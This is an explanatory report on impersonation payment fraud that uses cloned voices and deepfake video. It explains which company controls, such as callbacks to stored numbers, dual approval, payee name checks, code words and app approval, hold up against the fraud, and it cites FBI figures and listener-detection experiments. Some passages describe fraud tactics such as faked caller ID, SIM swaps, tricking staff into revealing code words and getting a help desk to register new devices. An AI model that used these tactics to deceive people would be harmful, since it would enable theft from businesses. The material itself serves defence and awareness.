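# Which company verification controls stop impersonation fraud that uses AI voices and video

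## How the fraud works and which controls are meant to stop it

Business email compromise (BEC) is fraud in which someone poses as a trusted person, such as the chief executive, a supplier, a lawyer or a colleague, to get an organization to make a payment or change payment details. The criminal makes contact by email and often also by phone or video. An employee authorized to send payments then sends one to an account the criminal controls, for what looks like an ordinary business reason.

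Companies defend against this fraud mostly with procedures. Staff call the supposed requester back on a number they already hold, or confirm the request through another channel. A second person approves the payment, and employers train staff to expect false requests. These procedures are older than convincing synthetic speech, and some depend on a familiar voice belonging to the person it sounds like. Software can now copy a particular person's voice or face, so companies need to know which procedures still work when a criminal can sound like the boss.

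### The main forms

*Business E-mail Compromise*, a 2016 notice from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), described the main forms of the fraud, which have changed little since.

In the false-executive form, often called CEO fraud, the criminal hacks an executive's email account or writes from an address that closely resembles the executive's. The criminal then asks the employee who normally handles transfers to make one. Sometimes the criminal instead writes directly to the company's bank, with instructions to send the money urgently.

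A fraudster posing as a supplier asks the company to change only the account number for an invoice it already expects to pay. The real supplier is often a firm the company has dealt with for years, and the request may come by email, fax or telephone.

The FBI describes criminals who take over an email account that an employee uses for work, then send payment requests from that real address to the business contacts stored in the account. The employee's firm may not learn of the fraud until one of those contacts asks about an invoice.

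A fraudster posing as a lawyer phones or emails an employee, claims to be handling something confidential or urgent, and presses the employee to act quickly or in secret. The call may come at the end of the day or the working week, as banks abroad are closing.

Later guidance describes the same basic scheme with more roles. The FBI's *Business Email Compromise Contributes To Large Scale Business Losses Nationwide* adds human resources staff and real estate representatives, and Bank of America's *How organizations combat business email compromise* adds consultants and customers. Some criminals want payroll records or tax forms instead of a transfer.

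According to the FBI, criminals study a company before they first contact it, until they know who makes its wire transfers and by what procedure. They ask for sums close to what the company normally pays, and fraudulent emails have coincided with the travel dates of the executives they imitate. A clerk who screens requests by whether they look odd will therefore let many fraudulent ones through.

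### One payment, from request to settlement

Suppose a manufacturer owes a parts supplier $80,000. Its accounts department receives an email from the supplier's usual address saying that the supplier has changed banks. The new account number is in an attached letter. If the email is fraudulent, the manufacturer has several chances to find out before it loses the money.

Staff training acts at the first point, when the request arrives. Employers teach people to recognize suspicious requests and to carry out the required checks. Bank of America wants employees to be sceptical of unusual requests, even from a known contact. Wells Fargo's *Helping you protect your payments as AI changes the fraud landscape* advises giving extra attention to anyone who moves money or manages suppliers, and stressing verification over speed. Recognizing suspicious requests and carrying out checks are rather different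 aims, because an employee who is poor at spotting fakes can still make the verification call every time.

A callback is an outbound call to the supposed requester, on a number the organization held before the request arrived. J.P. Morgan advises business customers to take the number from a system of record and to speak to the person responsible for the change. A call from the supplier does not count, and neither does a call to a number in a letter attached to the request. Callbacks therefore need a trusted contact record, which is a stored list of contacts and phone numbers that no incoming request can change by itself.

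Out-of-band confirmation means confirming a request through a channel separate from the one it came by. A callback is one form, and for a request from inside the company, walking over to the colleague's desk is another. In its 2016 notice, the FBI recommended arranging the second channel early in a business relationship and outside email, so that a criminal reading the mailbox cannot intercept the arrangement.

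If satisfied, the clerk then replaces the supplier's stored bank details and enters an $80,000 payment on the bank's website. The two actions can be weeks apart. A false account number entered in the supplier file in March will redirect payments for every genuine invoice from then on, and those payments will look routine to everyone who handles them.

Some banks offer a payee name check, which compares the name typed by the payer with the name on the receiving account before payment. In the European version, according to Banco de España's *New Verification of Payee service launches for free on 9 October 2025* (2025), the payer's bank sends the name to the payee's bank, which answers match, close match, no match, or verification not possible. If the answer is a close match, the payer sees the account holder's name. Britain has had a similar service since 2020, and Pay.UK's *Confirmation of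 Payee* reports that over 300 organizations make more than 2 million checks a day.

Banks in the EU must offer the check on all credit transfers, not only instant ones. But companies and other payers who are not consumers may waive it and opt back in later, according to Meußer, Huertas and Siebrecht in *Verification of Payee requirements (VoP) under the EU's Instant Payments Regulation (IPR)*. Whether a European company's payments go through the check therefore depends on what its treasury department chose.

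Dual authorization applies at the approval step. One person enters a payment, and a different person must approve it before it is sent. Banks also call this dual custody or dual approval. Kayhan (2024), in *Why Dual Approval Matters*, calls the two people the maker and the checker. In the Citi system Kayhan describes, the payment goes to a pool of checkers chosen in advance by the company, and one of them releases it from a separate device. Kayhan recommends having at least three possible approvers so that a holiday does not delay payments. The company also decides which types and sizes of payment need a checker, and one person can send any other payment alone.

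Wells Fargo's *Double your protection with dual custody* (2023) tells approvers never to assume that the first person verified anything, and to confirm any change themselves through a different channel. In the $80,000 example, a careful company would therefore confirm the change twice, once before entry and once before approval. The bank's software can require a second person to approve the payment, but it cannot make that person phone to confirm the change. Wells Fargo's *Tips to avoid business email compromise (BEC)* extends the two-person rule to new or changed payment instructions, so a second person would check the supplier file in March as well as the invoice in April.

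A J.P. Morgan page promoting the bank's account-validation service gives an invented example of these checks working together. A manager about to approve a payment sees that the invoice names "ABC Consulting Group" while the account belongs to "ABC Consulting LLC". The company has dealt with the supplier for five years, but the account is three days old. The manager holds the payment, and a call to the chief financial officer on a known number reveals the fraud. The name mismatch alone would have been easy to dismiss, since firms often trade under slightly different names.

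After approval, the bank has to decide whether to release the money. In the United States, its duties come from Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model commercial law that the states have enacted. The North Carolina General Assembly's *§ 25-4A-201. Security procedure* defines a security procedure as one that the bank and its customer agree on to verify that a payment order is the customer's or to detect errors in it. The procedure can include codes, biometrics and callbacks from the bank. Under the New York State Senate's *Authorized and Verified Payment Orders*, an order that the bank has verified by the agreed procedure can bind the customer even when nobody at the company authorized it.

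BEC fits badly into this scheme because the bank's procedure tests whether the order came from the manufacturer, and it did. Passwords and security tokens don't show whether the account belongs to the parts supplier. Banks sometimes flag a payment because the pattern is unusual, and J.P. Morgan may then phone the customer and ask whether anyone made a callback to a trusted number. This check still depends on how well the customer carried out the callback.

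The last stage is settlement, when the money reaches the receiving account. *One Phone Call Can Stop Your Organization from Being a Business Email Compromise Victim* (Kahn, 2021) cites an official of Nacha, which manages the rules for US bank-to-bank payments, as saying that wire transfers are generally final and irreversible. J.P. Morgan tells its customers that they bear the losses on any payment made with an authorized user's credentials, and that it cannot guarantee it will recover the money.

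Victims sometimes recover the money. In April 2025, a city government in Oregon reported a fraudulent transfer of over $6 million. The receiving account had been used in a fraud against a home buyer a month earlier, so the receiving bank had already frozen it. That bank queried the new wire, and the city's bank was able to issue a recall. The city was lucky that the criminals had reused an account, and a company can count only on controls that act before settlement.

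### What an imitated voice or face adds

The false lawyer of 2016 already used the telephone, and didn't need technology to imitate the real lawyer's voice because the employee had never heard it. Voice imitation becomes useful when the employee knows the voice of the person being impersonated.

A voice clone is synthetic speech that imitates a particular person's voice. OpenAI's Voice Engine, which the company previewed in March 2024, needed only a single 15-second recording to make one, and most senior executives have been recorded for far longer than that in interviews and investor calls. Real-time impersonation uses a synthetic voice or face in a live conversation, so the impostor can answer questions. An employee with doubts could expose a recorded message by asking almost any question, because a recording can't answer.

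The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) says synthetic content is increasingly difficult to detect and easier to make, and lists voice cloning as a way to request wire payments. The FBI's 2016 definition of BEC covered compromised email accounts, and the current one also includes phone numbers and virtual meeting applications. Outside BEC, the report describes cloned voices of relatives in distress and investment scams that use fake celebrities and chief executives in video calls. It also describes job interviews in which the speaker's lips do not quite match the speech, or a cough is heard but not seen. Criminals are therefore using live imitation, some of it clumsy. Experiments are needed to measure how often people notice, because complaints come mostly from cases that somebody eventually noticed.

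The engineering firm Arup lost about $25 million in 2024 after an employee in Hong Kong joined a video call with what appeared to be senior colleagues.

Wells Fargo now suggests that companies adopt detection tools for executive communications, and that people who handle high-risk requests agree on a spoken code word in advance. The code word does not require anyone to judge whether a voice is real. By comparison, when an FBI agent was asked what defeats these frauds at the event Kahn reported on in 2021, the agent answered, "A phone call." The agent meant human contact and spoken confirmation. The protection could come from hearing a familiar voice or from the company dialling the number itself, but the agent did not say which.

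### How large the problem is

The best-known figures come from complaints to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). In 2025, business email compromise (BEC) was the second most costly type of crime reported there, after investment fraud. It accounted for about 15% of all losses and 2.5% of complaints. The average loss per BEC complaint was about $123,000, compared with $20,699 for all complaints.

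| Complaints to IC3 | Number | Reported losses |
|---|---|---|
| BEC, 2023 | 21,489 | $2.95 billion |
| BEC, 2024 | 21,442 | $2.77 billion |
| BEC, 2025 | 24,768 | $3.05 billion |
| BEC mentioning AI, 2025 | 135 | $30.3 million |

The last row is new because the 2025 report was the first in IC3's 25 years to include a section on AI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*. Across all crimes, 22,364 complaints mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, including $632 million from investment scams. Of these complaints, 135 involved BEC. They made up about 0.5% of all BEC complaints and 1% of BEC losses.

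The FBI applies the AI label when the information in a complaint refers to AI, so the count of 135 BEC complaints depends on what victims knew or guessed. The label can cover both cloned voices and fake emails from the chief executive written by a chatbot. The count therefore doesn't show how many cases involved voice clones, or how many BEC cases involved AI overall.

The true figure for AI-written text is probably much higher, because a fluent email doesn't show whether a person or an AI wrote it. The gap is likely smaller for cloned voices, because once the money is missing, the company asks the real finance director about the call and learns that the caller was an impostor, though it may assume the impostor was just a good mimic. Even if criminals used synthetic voices or video in ten times as many cases as the label suggests, that would be only about one BEC complaint in eighteen. Most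 BEC still needs no synthetic media, because a plausible email and a new account number are enough.

The loss totals also leave out most of the fraud that controls stop. When the clerk in the $80,000 example makes the callback and stops the payment, the company loses nothing and has little reason to file a complaint. A rise in losses therefore doesn't show whether controls got worse or attempts increased. The BEC category also includes individuals, such as home buyers who wire a deposit to a fake title company. People aged 60 or over filed 4,566 of the 2025 complaints, some for a business and some for themselves.

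Some victims never report their losses. The Consumer Federation of America estimated that online scams and crimes cost $148.2 billion in 2025, over seven times what victims reported to the FBI, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). That estimate covers every kind of online scam, so the multiple for BEC could be quite different. A company's accountants will usually notice a missing $123,000, but its directors may not report the loss because they don't want customers to hear about it.

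The FBI's *Business Email Compromise* (2024) gives a much larger figure of $55.5 billion for October 2013 to December 2023. It does not belong in the same series as the annual figures above because it counts "exposed" losses worldwide and draws on police reports and bank filings as well as complaints to IC3.

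## What each control depends on, and what a convincing voice or face changes

A cloned voice can defeat a check only where the check depends on somebody recognizing the voice. In the $80,000 example, a clerk who dials the parts supplier's number from the company's own records reaches the supplier rather than the criminal, so the quality of the imitation makes no difference. If the clerk instead relies on a call from someone claiming to be the supplier, the imitation may determine whether the fraud succeeds. Most controls rely on something other than a voice, such as a stored phone number or a registered device, but criminals can attack these too.

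### What a callback establishes

A clerk who makes a callback learns whether the person who answers a particular phone number confirms the request. That confirmation is good evidence only if the number was the supplier's when the company stored it, nobody has tampered with the record since, the phone network still connects the number to the supplier, and whoever answers knows whether the request is genuine. The clerk doesn't need to know the supplier's voice, so a new employee can make the callback as well as someone who has dealt with the supplier for ten years.

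JPMorgan Chase's *Performing a proper callback* describes the callback as "the only true way to protect against BEC". That is too strong, since most of the page is about how callbacks fail.

One mistake is to accept an incoming call instead of making an outgoing one. A criminal who controls the supplier's mailbox can read the clerk's request for a call and then make the call. Citi's *Beneficiary Change Request* gives an example in which a clerk follows company policy and replies that a change of bank details needs a callback. The supposed supplier answers that he is travelling, can't take calls on his usual number, and has asked a colleague to help. The "colleague" soon phones, and the clerk makes the change, probably believing that this call was the callback.

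Caller ID makes incoming calls look safer than they are. Citi's *Fraud and Cybersecurity Case Study* describes a US manufacturer that lost over $3 million in 2024. A finance manager received an email about a secret overseas acquisition from someone posing as the chief operating officer, then a call that displayed the officer's real number. The criminal had faked the display, which is much easier than taking over the line. Hanging up and dialling that number would have reached the real officer. Citi doesn't mention a cloned voice.

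A clerk who dials out can still reach the criminal if the number comes from the email or an attached invoice. Looking the number up online is not much better. J.P. Morgan warns customers not to use a search engine even to find the bank's own website, because criminals create fake sites and fake search results.

The trusted contact record solves this problem only while it stays accurate. A criminal can report a new phone number in March and a new bank account in April. When the clerk calls back in April, as the written rules require, the call reaches the criminal. JPMorgan Chase tells companies never to update contact information based on an incoming call, but also to update their database continually. The two pieces of advice conflict slightly, because every update is a chance to insert a false number. A company can follow both if it treats a new phone number as seriously as a new bank account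 and calls the old number before storing the new one.

If a supplier's old number no longer works, the clerk needs another way to reach the supplier. Login systems have the same problem when users lose their phones. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) says replacing lost credentials is the weak point in many authentication systems, because few good ways to identify the user remain and organizations tend to choose cheap ones. When a person handles the replacement, a criminal can try to persuade them to approve it. A company can prepare by storing a second contact for each large supplier.

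Finally, a criminal may answer the call even when the phone number on record is correct. In a SIM swap, a criminal persuades a mobile operator to move someone's number to a SIM card in the criminal's phone, which then receives calls to that number. SecurityWeek's *When Identity Verification Fails* describes such an attack on its author's mobile account, which began with a seemingly routine customer service call.

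A cloned voice can weaken even a properly made callback if a criminal has diverted the line. A treasurer who calls the finance director and hears a stranger will be suspicious, but loses that accidental safeguard if the stranger can speak live in the director's voice. A clerk calling a supplier they have never met doesn't have this safeguard. The attack is difficult because the criminal has to take over the right line shortly before the callback, have the voice ready, and hope the owner doesn't notice that their phone is dead.

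### Telephone checks in the NIST guideline

Online services send login codes by text message and phone call, so security specialists have had to think hard about diverted phone lines. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025), also known as SP 800-63B, sets out the current US government rules for logins to online services. It doesn't tell companies how to phone their suppliers, but much of its reasoning applies to those calls too.

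NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* defines an out-of-band device as one that the user possesses and controls, and that the service can reach over an independent second channel. Both channels may end on the same device, provided it does not leak information from one to the other without the user's participation. A call to a director's phone can therefore confirm an email sent from the same phone. By the same reasoning, a message on the company's chat system is poor confirmation of an email if one password opens both, because a criminal with that password can use both.

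The chapter bars email as an out-of-band channel for logins. It allows the telephone network but classes it as "restricted", the only method currently in that category. An organization that uses a restricted method must assess and accept the risk, warn its users, offer them an alternative, and plan for the possibility that NIST will stop allowing it. Before sending a code by phone, the service should consider warning signs such as a recent SIM change or a number moved to another operator. Changing the stored phone number counts as registering a new credential and requires the same checks.

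A company can easily copy the last of these rules. The warning signs are harder to copy, because a clerk normally can't see whether a supplier's number recently moved to a new SIM card. For a large payment, the company could also call a second stored number, preferably an office line, so that diverting one mobile would not be enough for the fraud to succeed.

According to NIST's *Change Log*, the 2025 revision also forbids services to identify users by automated voice comparison. The rule applies only to software, but a company would need a good reason to accept a clerk's recognition of a voice as proof of identity when the government doesn't accept automated comparison. The revision also dropped an earlier ban on internet phone numbers, so under this standard a supplier's move to internet telephony is no reason to stop using callbacks.

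Asking the supplier to read out the new account number during a callback would expose details that a criminal altered on the way. If the clerk only asks whether the supplier sent new bank details, the supplier may honestly answer yes, because they did send real ones. Some login systems had a similar weakness. They showed the user a code on each channel and asked them to press "approve" on the second device if the two codes matched. NIST no longer accepts this method because it makes users more likely to approve without comparing the codes. The user now has to transfer the code from one channel to the other.

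### Video calls that the requester starts

The *Joint Advisory on Scams Involving Digital Manipulation*, issued in March 2025 by the Singapore Police Force, Monetary Authority of Singapore and Cyber Security Agency of Singapore, describes a fraud in which the scammers also provide the confirmation of their own request. An employee receives a WhatsApp message from a supposed company executive, with an invitation to a live Zoom call. On the call, people who look like senior executives tell the employee to transfer company money for a project or an investment. Supposed investors or officials of the monetary authority sometimes join them. A supposed company lawyer then sends a non-disclosure agreement or a board letter to the employee's personal email address.

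By this point the employee has had a chat message, a video meeting and an email from several people who all agree. The criminals supplied all three channels, so the employee can't learn from their agreement what the real executives want, even though it must feel like strong confirmation. Seeing more people on the call doesn't help either, because whoever sends the invitations decides who appears.

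Out-of-band confirmation therefore requires the employee to start the contact, using a number or address from the company's own records. A video call can confirm an email if the employee arranges the call by ringing the executive's stored number, but not if the link to the call came in the email. Some of the Singapore victims could have made the check that later revealed the fraud before they paid. When they checked with their real executives and lawyers, they learned that none of them had joined a call or authorized a transfer.

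This is the clearest case of technology removing an assumption that a control depended on. A few years ago, criminals had no practical way to imitate a familiar face in live conversation, so an employee who joined a video call through a criminal's link would not have seen the boss there, even though the procedure was faulty. The Singapore agencies still suggest looking for flaws in the sound and picture, among other precautions. Citi's *AI Deepfake* (2026) warns companies that they usually cannot rely on visual cues alone, which seems the safer assumption when a wrong guess can cost millions.

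### Code words, shared memories and approval in an app

A code word, which Wells Fargo suggests for high-risk requests, can expose an impostor whose imitation is perfect, as long as only the right people know the word.

A criminal with two cloned voices could get the code word by asking for it. They could ring the finance director as the treasurer, ask for the word "to be safe", and then ring the treasurer as the finance director and repeat it. NIST describes the same weakness in login codes that people type in by hand. These codes aren't tied to one session, so an impostor who obtains one can pass it straight on to the real service.

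Changing the code word often limits how long a stolen one is useful. In Global Finance's *Deepfakes Put Corporate Finance At Risk*, Stuart Madnick, a professor of information technology at MIT Sloan School of Management, suggests issuing a new word daily or even for each transaction. A word that a criminal overheard last month would then fail, but one obtained two minutes ago would still work. The company also has to get each new word to employees, and if it does so by email, anyone reading the mailbox gets the word too. Even a correct word shows only that the caller knows it, not that the account number on the invoice is right.

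Colleagues who know each other well can ask about shared memories instead, as Madnick has done. This needs no preparation, and a criminal can't easily rehearse for a question the employee has just thought of. But a clerk has no shared memories with most suppliers, and a criminal who has read a director's email for weeks may know about the director's holiday or new dog. An impostor can also say there is no time for questions, and a junior employee may not feel able to insist. NIST tells online services not to prompt users for security questions, such as the name of a first pet, when they choose passwords. An improvised question between colleagues is better than that, but a payment procedure still shouldn't depend on it.

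To use approval in an authenticated app, the company registers a device to a particular person. When a payment is waiting, the app shows the payee and the amount, and the person approves or rejects it there. The approval covers only that payment, and no one has to judge a voice. A criminal on the phone can still ask the person to approve the payment, but must persuade them while they are looking at the payee's name.

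This works only if the person reads the screen. NIST describes "authentication fatigue", in which an attacker sends repeated requests until the user approves one to make them stop. A busy director with thirty genuine payments to release may also approve requests without reading them, even without an attacker. For logins, NIST recommends making the user transfer a code between the channels. For payments, an app could ask the approver to type the last digits of the account number from the supplier file, which would force a comparison.

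App approval also depends on the company registering the right device. A voice clone is useless against the app, but a criminal may use one to ring the help desk as the director, report a lost phone, and ask to register a new one. Companies that adopt app approval therefore need a callback or an in-person visit before replacing a device, or the help desk becomes the weak point.

### Second approvers and limits in the payment system

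Dual authorization depends on the payment system requiring a second person's approval and on that person being able to notice something the first person missed. Enforcing the second approval is mostly a matter of software. Citi's *Why Dual Approval Matters* calls for separate login credentials for the two people and warns that sharing them may weaken the control. Two-person approval was the usual process at the manufacturer that lost over $3 million, but the finance manager bypassed it.

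Citi's *Deepfake Fraud Defense Framework* recommends payment controls that can still work after a criminal has deceived an employee. They include a second approver, fixed limits on transfer amounts, and templates that restrict payments to instructions approved in advance. None of these depends on anyone's ability to recognize a voice. A limit caps what one deceived person can send, though it does not detect fraud. Templates stop a transfer to a new account unless the criminal also persuades someone to approve a new template.

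These claims come from Citi, which sells the payment system. In its companion guide, Citi is more cautious and warns that approval processes alone are usually not enough, because criminals use urgency and secrecy to obtain exceptions. If a trusted colleague tells an approver that the chief operating officer has just phoned about a confidential deal, the approver isn't judging the payment independently.

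### Why compliance can matter more than a better check

A simple calculation shows how much depends on whether staff make the check at all. Let c be the compliance rate, the share of risky requests on which staff carry out the required check as written. Let d be the detection rate, the chance that the check exposes a fraud when staff do carry it out. If the company has no other control, then

chance of stopping a fraud = c × d.

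The values below are illustrative, not measurements.

| | Compliance rate c | Detection rate d | Chance of stopping the fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.665 |
| Better check | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.693 |
| Better compliance | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.903 |

In 1,000 attempted frauds, the company at the starting point would stop about 665. Improving its check would stop another 28, while getting staff to use the existing check more often would instead stop about 238 more. The gains differ because the check was already close to perfect and compliance was not. A company with excellent compliance but a poor check, such as calling whatever number is on the invoice, would gain more from improving the check.

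Compliance is a fixed number in the formula, but criminals work to lower it. Staff may make the callback on 95% of routine supplier changes but on far fewer requests from an angry chief executive at five on a Friday. If compliance fell to 0.40 on those requests, the chance of stopping the fraud would be 0.38, even if average compliance stayed high. A cloned voice probably does much of its harm by lowering compliance. The callback is as reliable as before, but an employee who thinks they have just spoken to the boss sees little reason to make one.

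A rule that requires staff to call back only when a request seems suspicious depends on their ability to notice suspicious requests, which a good clone reduces. Requiring a callback for every change of bank details avoids this problem because staff don't have to judge whether the request is suspicious.

Managers also need to know whether the callbacks took place. In one of J.P. Morgan's scenarios, the bank flags a suspicious payment, but the company dismisses the alert because it assumes its staff followed the procedure. The company later finds that a junior employee skipped the callback. The bank advises companies that receive an alert to verify each step, including which number the employee dialled.

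### Why two approvers may be little better than one

A second calculation applies to dual authorization. Suppose each of two approvers misses a fraudulent payment with probability p. If their mistakes are independent, both miss it with probability p². If their mistakes tend to coincide, the probability is higher. With a correlation r between the two misses,

chance that both miss = p² + r × p(1 − p).

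The formula is a rearrangement of the definition of correlation, with each approver scored 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. The covariance of the two scores is the chance that both miss, minus p². Each score has variance p(1 − p), and the correlation is the covariance divided by that variance.

If p = 0.3, again only as an illustration, one approver alone would let through 30% of fraudulent payments, and two independent approvers would let through 9%. If r = 0.8, two approvers would let through 0.09 + 0.8 × 0.21 = 0.258, or about 26%, so the second approver achieves very little. Once the first approver has missed a fraud, the second would miss it 86% of the time at r = 0.8, compared with 30% if the two were independent.

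Shared information raises r. Two approvers are likely to make the same mistake if they read the same forged invoice, if they joined the same fake video call, or if the checker relies on the maker's word that someone phoned the supplier. Live imitation can raise the correlation further, because a criminal can invite both approvers to one meeting and persuade them together. If the checker makes a separate callback, r should fall because the callback brings new information. Adding approvers who have no new information helps less than it seems, even in a system such as Citi's that allows up to nine levels of approval. Only experiments can settle how strongly the mistakes of real approvers coincide.

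### The deceived requester

All of these controls can work perfectly and still let a fraud through if the criminal has fooled the executive who requests the payment. When the clerk calls the right number to check, this deceived requester sincerely confirms the fraudulent payment. At the Italian private bank Fideuram, according to Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026), a false message and a cloned lawyer's voice deceived the chairman, who then instructed his finance department to arrange the transfers. If the department had called him back to check, he would probably have confirmed them.

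A supplier's staff can also confirm a fraudulent request in good faith. JPMorgan Chase gives the example of a clerk who calls an accounting employee at the supplier. The employee isn't sure and emails the supplier's finance chief to ask. Criminals control the finance chief's mailbox, so they reply with a confirmation, which the employee passes on to the clerk.

JPMorgan Chase recommends speaking to the person accountable for the change. This works when a fraudster impersonates a supplier, because the supplier's finance chief knows whether the firm has changed banks. It doesn't work when an executive has been deceived, because the executive is the accountable person and has already decided to pay. Code words and app approval don't help either, because the executive knows the word and owns the registered device. A second approver might object, but would have to tell the executive, who may be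 the chairman, that they had been fooled.

Finance staff therefore have to trace the instruction past the executive to its origin. When JPMorgan Chase phones a customer about a payment, its staff also ask how the customer received the instructions and who validated them. A finance department could ask its own executives the same questions. If the chairman answers that a lawyer phoned, finance staff should call the law firm on a number that didn't come from the lawyer. If the lawyer was acting for the parent company's chief executive, they should call the chief executive too. They can stop when they reach someone who knows first-hand why the company owes the money.

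Verification also has to cover the payee. When a criminal diverts a real supplier's payment, the company can check with the supplier. Citi recommends sending a small test payment to the new account and confirming with the legitimate payee that it arrived. The real supplier would reply that it had received nothing. If the criminals have invented an acquisition, there is no legitimate payee to ask, and they will confirm that the payment arrived. A payee name check may also return a match, because the criminals can give the account holder's true name when they invent the deal. The finance department then has to ask for evidence that the deal exists, such as a contract that the company's legal department recognizes.

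This is slow and somewhat awkward. A company could not do it for every invoice, but could for large payments to new accounts, which are uncommon in most businesses. The rule would have to apply to executives as well as clerks. Many callback procedures cover the accounts department, but a chairman who receives an urgent call from a familiar voice may have no procedure to follow.

### The assumptions compared

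The table lists what each control takes for granted and how live imitation of a voice or face affects it.

| Control | What it assumes | Does live imitation remove the assumption? |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing a voice or face | The employee can tell the real person from an imitation | Yes, if the imitation is good enough |
| Incoming call or video meeting started by the requester | A familiar person on the call must be genuine | Yes |
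| Callback to a stored number | The record is correct, the line reaches its owner, and staff make the call | No, but it may persuade staff to skip the call, and it helps a criminal who has diverted the line |
| Code word | Only the right people know the word | No, but an impostor may trick one of them into revealing it |
| Question about a shared memory | The criminal does not know and cannot find the answer | No, though stolen emails may contain the answer |
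| App approval showing payee and amount | The right person holds the device and reads the screen | No, but an impostor may persuade a help desk to register another device |
| Dual authorization | The system requires a second person, who judges the payment separately | Not if the second person checks independently; yes if both rely on the same call |
| Payee name check | The payer knows the right name, and the criminal's account has a different one | No |
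| Training to spot fakes | Fakes contain flaws that people can notice | Increasingly, as the imitations improve |
| Training to follow the procedure | Staff will follow it under pressure | No, but a familiar voice adds to the pressure |
| Tracing the instruction to its origin | Someone can reach the first source independently and is willing to question an executive | No |

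## Experiments on detecting synthetic voices and faces

If an employee notices that a caller's voice is synthetic and hangs up, the company needs no other control for that call. Researchers have measured how often people notice, mostly by playing recordings to volunteers and asking which are real. The volunteers often do little better than chance when the voice clones are good. Experiments with live calls are harder to run, but one suggests that people may do what a caller asks even when they think the voice is artificial.

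### How the tests keep score

In a typical test, half the recordings are real and half are synthetic. The hit rate is the share of fakes that a listener calls fake, and the false alarm rate is the share of real recordings that the listener calls fake. Someone who calls everything fake has a perfect hit rate but gets every real recording wrong, so their accuracy is 50%, the same as random guessing. We therefore need the false alarm rate to interpret a high hit rate.

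Many researchers combine the two rates into a measure of sensitivity, written d′:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate).

Here z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations from the mean of a normal distribution. A listener who labels real recordings fake as often as fake ones has a d′ of zero. One who catches 84% of fakes and wrongly flags 16% of real recordings has a d′ of about 2.

### Cloned voices in listening tests

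Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned the voices of 220 people using the commercial service ElevenLabs. They then ran two tests with different listeners.

In the first test, 304 people heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. The researchers did not tell them that some voices were synthetic. Listeners judged the speaker to be the same about 80% of the time when one clip was real and the other was a clone of that person's voice. The typical listener made the same mistake only 11% of the time when the clips came from two real people with similar voices.

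In the second test, 300 people were told that some voices were synthetic, given two examples of each kind, and asked to classify single clips. They correctly labelled 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices. That is better than chance, but an employee with the same rates would miss about four in ten clones and mistake about a third of genuine callers for clones.

Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, found that listeners were even worse at telling clones from real voices. They cloned 40 speakers from about four minutes of recordings each, also with ElevenLabs, and played single sentences to 50 listeners. The listeners called 42% of the clones and 38% of the real voices fake. By the formula above, d′ is z(0.42) − z(0.38), or about 0.10, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. The researchers repeated the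 test with 50 new listeners and added AI voices that did not copy anyone. Listeners identified 61% of these voices as fake, but only 30% of the clones.

| Test | Clones called fake | Real voices called fake | Accuracy with equal numbers of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Barrington and colleagues | 61% | 33% | 64% |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones and real voices | 42% | 38% | 52% |
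| Lavan and colleagues, with invented voices added | 30% | 28% | 51% |

Editing may explain part of the gap between the two teams' results. Lavan and colleagues removed breaths, clicks and background noise from every recording, real or synthetic. In the other experiment, the six clips that every listener classified correctly were all real and contained mouth clicks, background noise and "ums". A criminal can also pick the best take for a voicemail but cannot take back a bad sentence when speaking live through a clone, so live fakes may be somewhat easier to notice than edited ones.

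Barrington and colleagues also found that people judged longer and unscripted clips more accurately. Their clips averaged about five seconds, much shorter than most business calls. They suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions to keep them talking. This seems sensible, although their follow-up with 30 listeners was too small to separate the effect of length from that of unscripted speech.

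Scam scripts do not seem to make synthetic voices easy to spot. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played 22 people the opening lines of fake bank, tax and prize calls. Most listeners took six of the eight AI clips for human and five of the eight human clips for AI. The reported accuracy of 37.5% is odd, because guessing should give about 50%, and the paper's near-zero d′ also implies about 50%. The exact figure deserves little weight because the study had so few listeners and only two human speakers.

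Reviews of older experiments give similar but less precise results. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) pooled 56 papers with 86,155 participants and found an average accuracy of 55.5%, not significantly above chance. The average for audio alone was 62%, with a 95% confidence interval of 38% to 83%. The interval is probably this wide because the experiments used such different fakes. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (Gohsen, Libera and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 12 voice studies, many of which reported accuracy between 60% and 80%. The choice of voice generator alone could change accuracy by up to 20%, so an average over several years of generators is a poor guide to how well employees will detect the fake voices they hear next year.

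### Faces

People are not much better at detecting synthetic faces than synthetic voices. Diel and colleagues found 57% accuracy for video, again not clearly above chance. For still images, Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026) pooled 36 studies in *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* and found 56% accuracy, which was above chance but too low to protect a payment.

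In *You Can't Spot a Deepfake*, Arisoy, Huq and colleagues (2026) report higher accuracy, about 80% overall. They showed viewers silent clips, mostly of celebrities, with no time limit. The clips came from collections that included older face swaps. Viewers still accepted 27% of the fakes as real, but they correctly identified human look-alikes 95% of the time.

The same experiment tested whether people detect a fake without being aware of it. The researchers recorded viewers' brain activity and eye movements and found no significant difference between real and fake videos, although brain activity did differ for the look-alikes. If the brain doesn't register a fake, advice to "trust your gut" about a face on a video call is unlikely to help. The result is limited to this equipment and these clips, and a live call with sound gives people more cues.

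Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, found that people detected both faces and voices at above-chance rates, but that skill with one did not carry over to the other. If a company wants to send doubtful calls to the few employees who are good at detecting fakes, those who do well on a test with faces may not be able to detect a synthetic voice on the phone.

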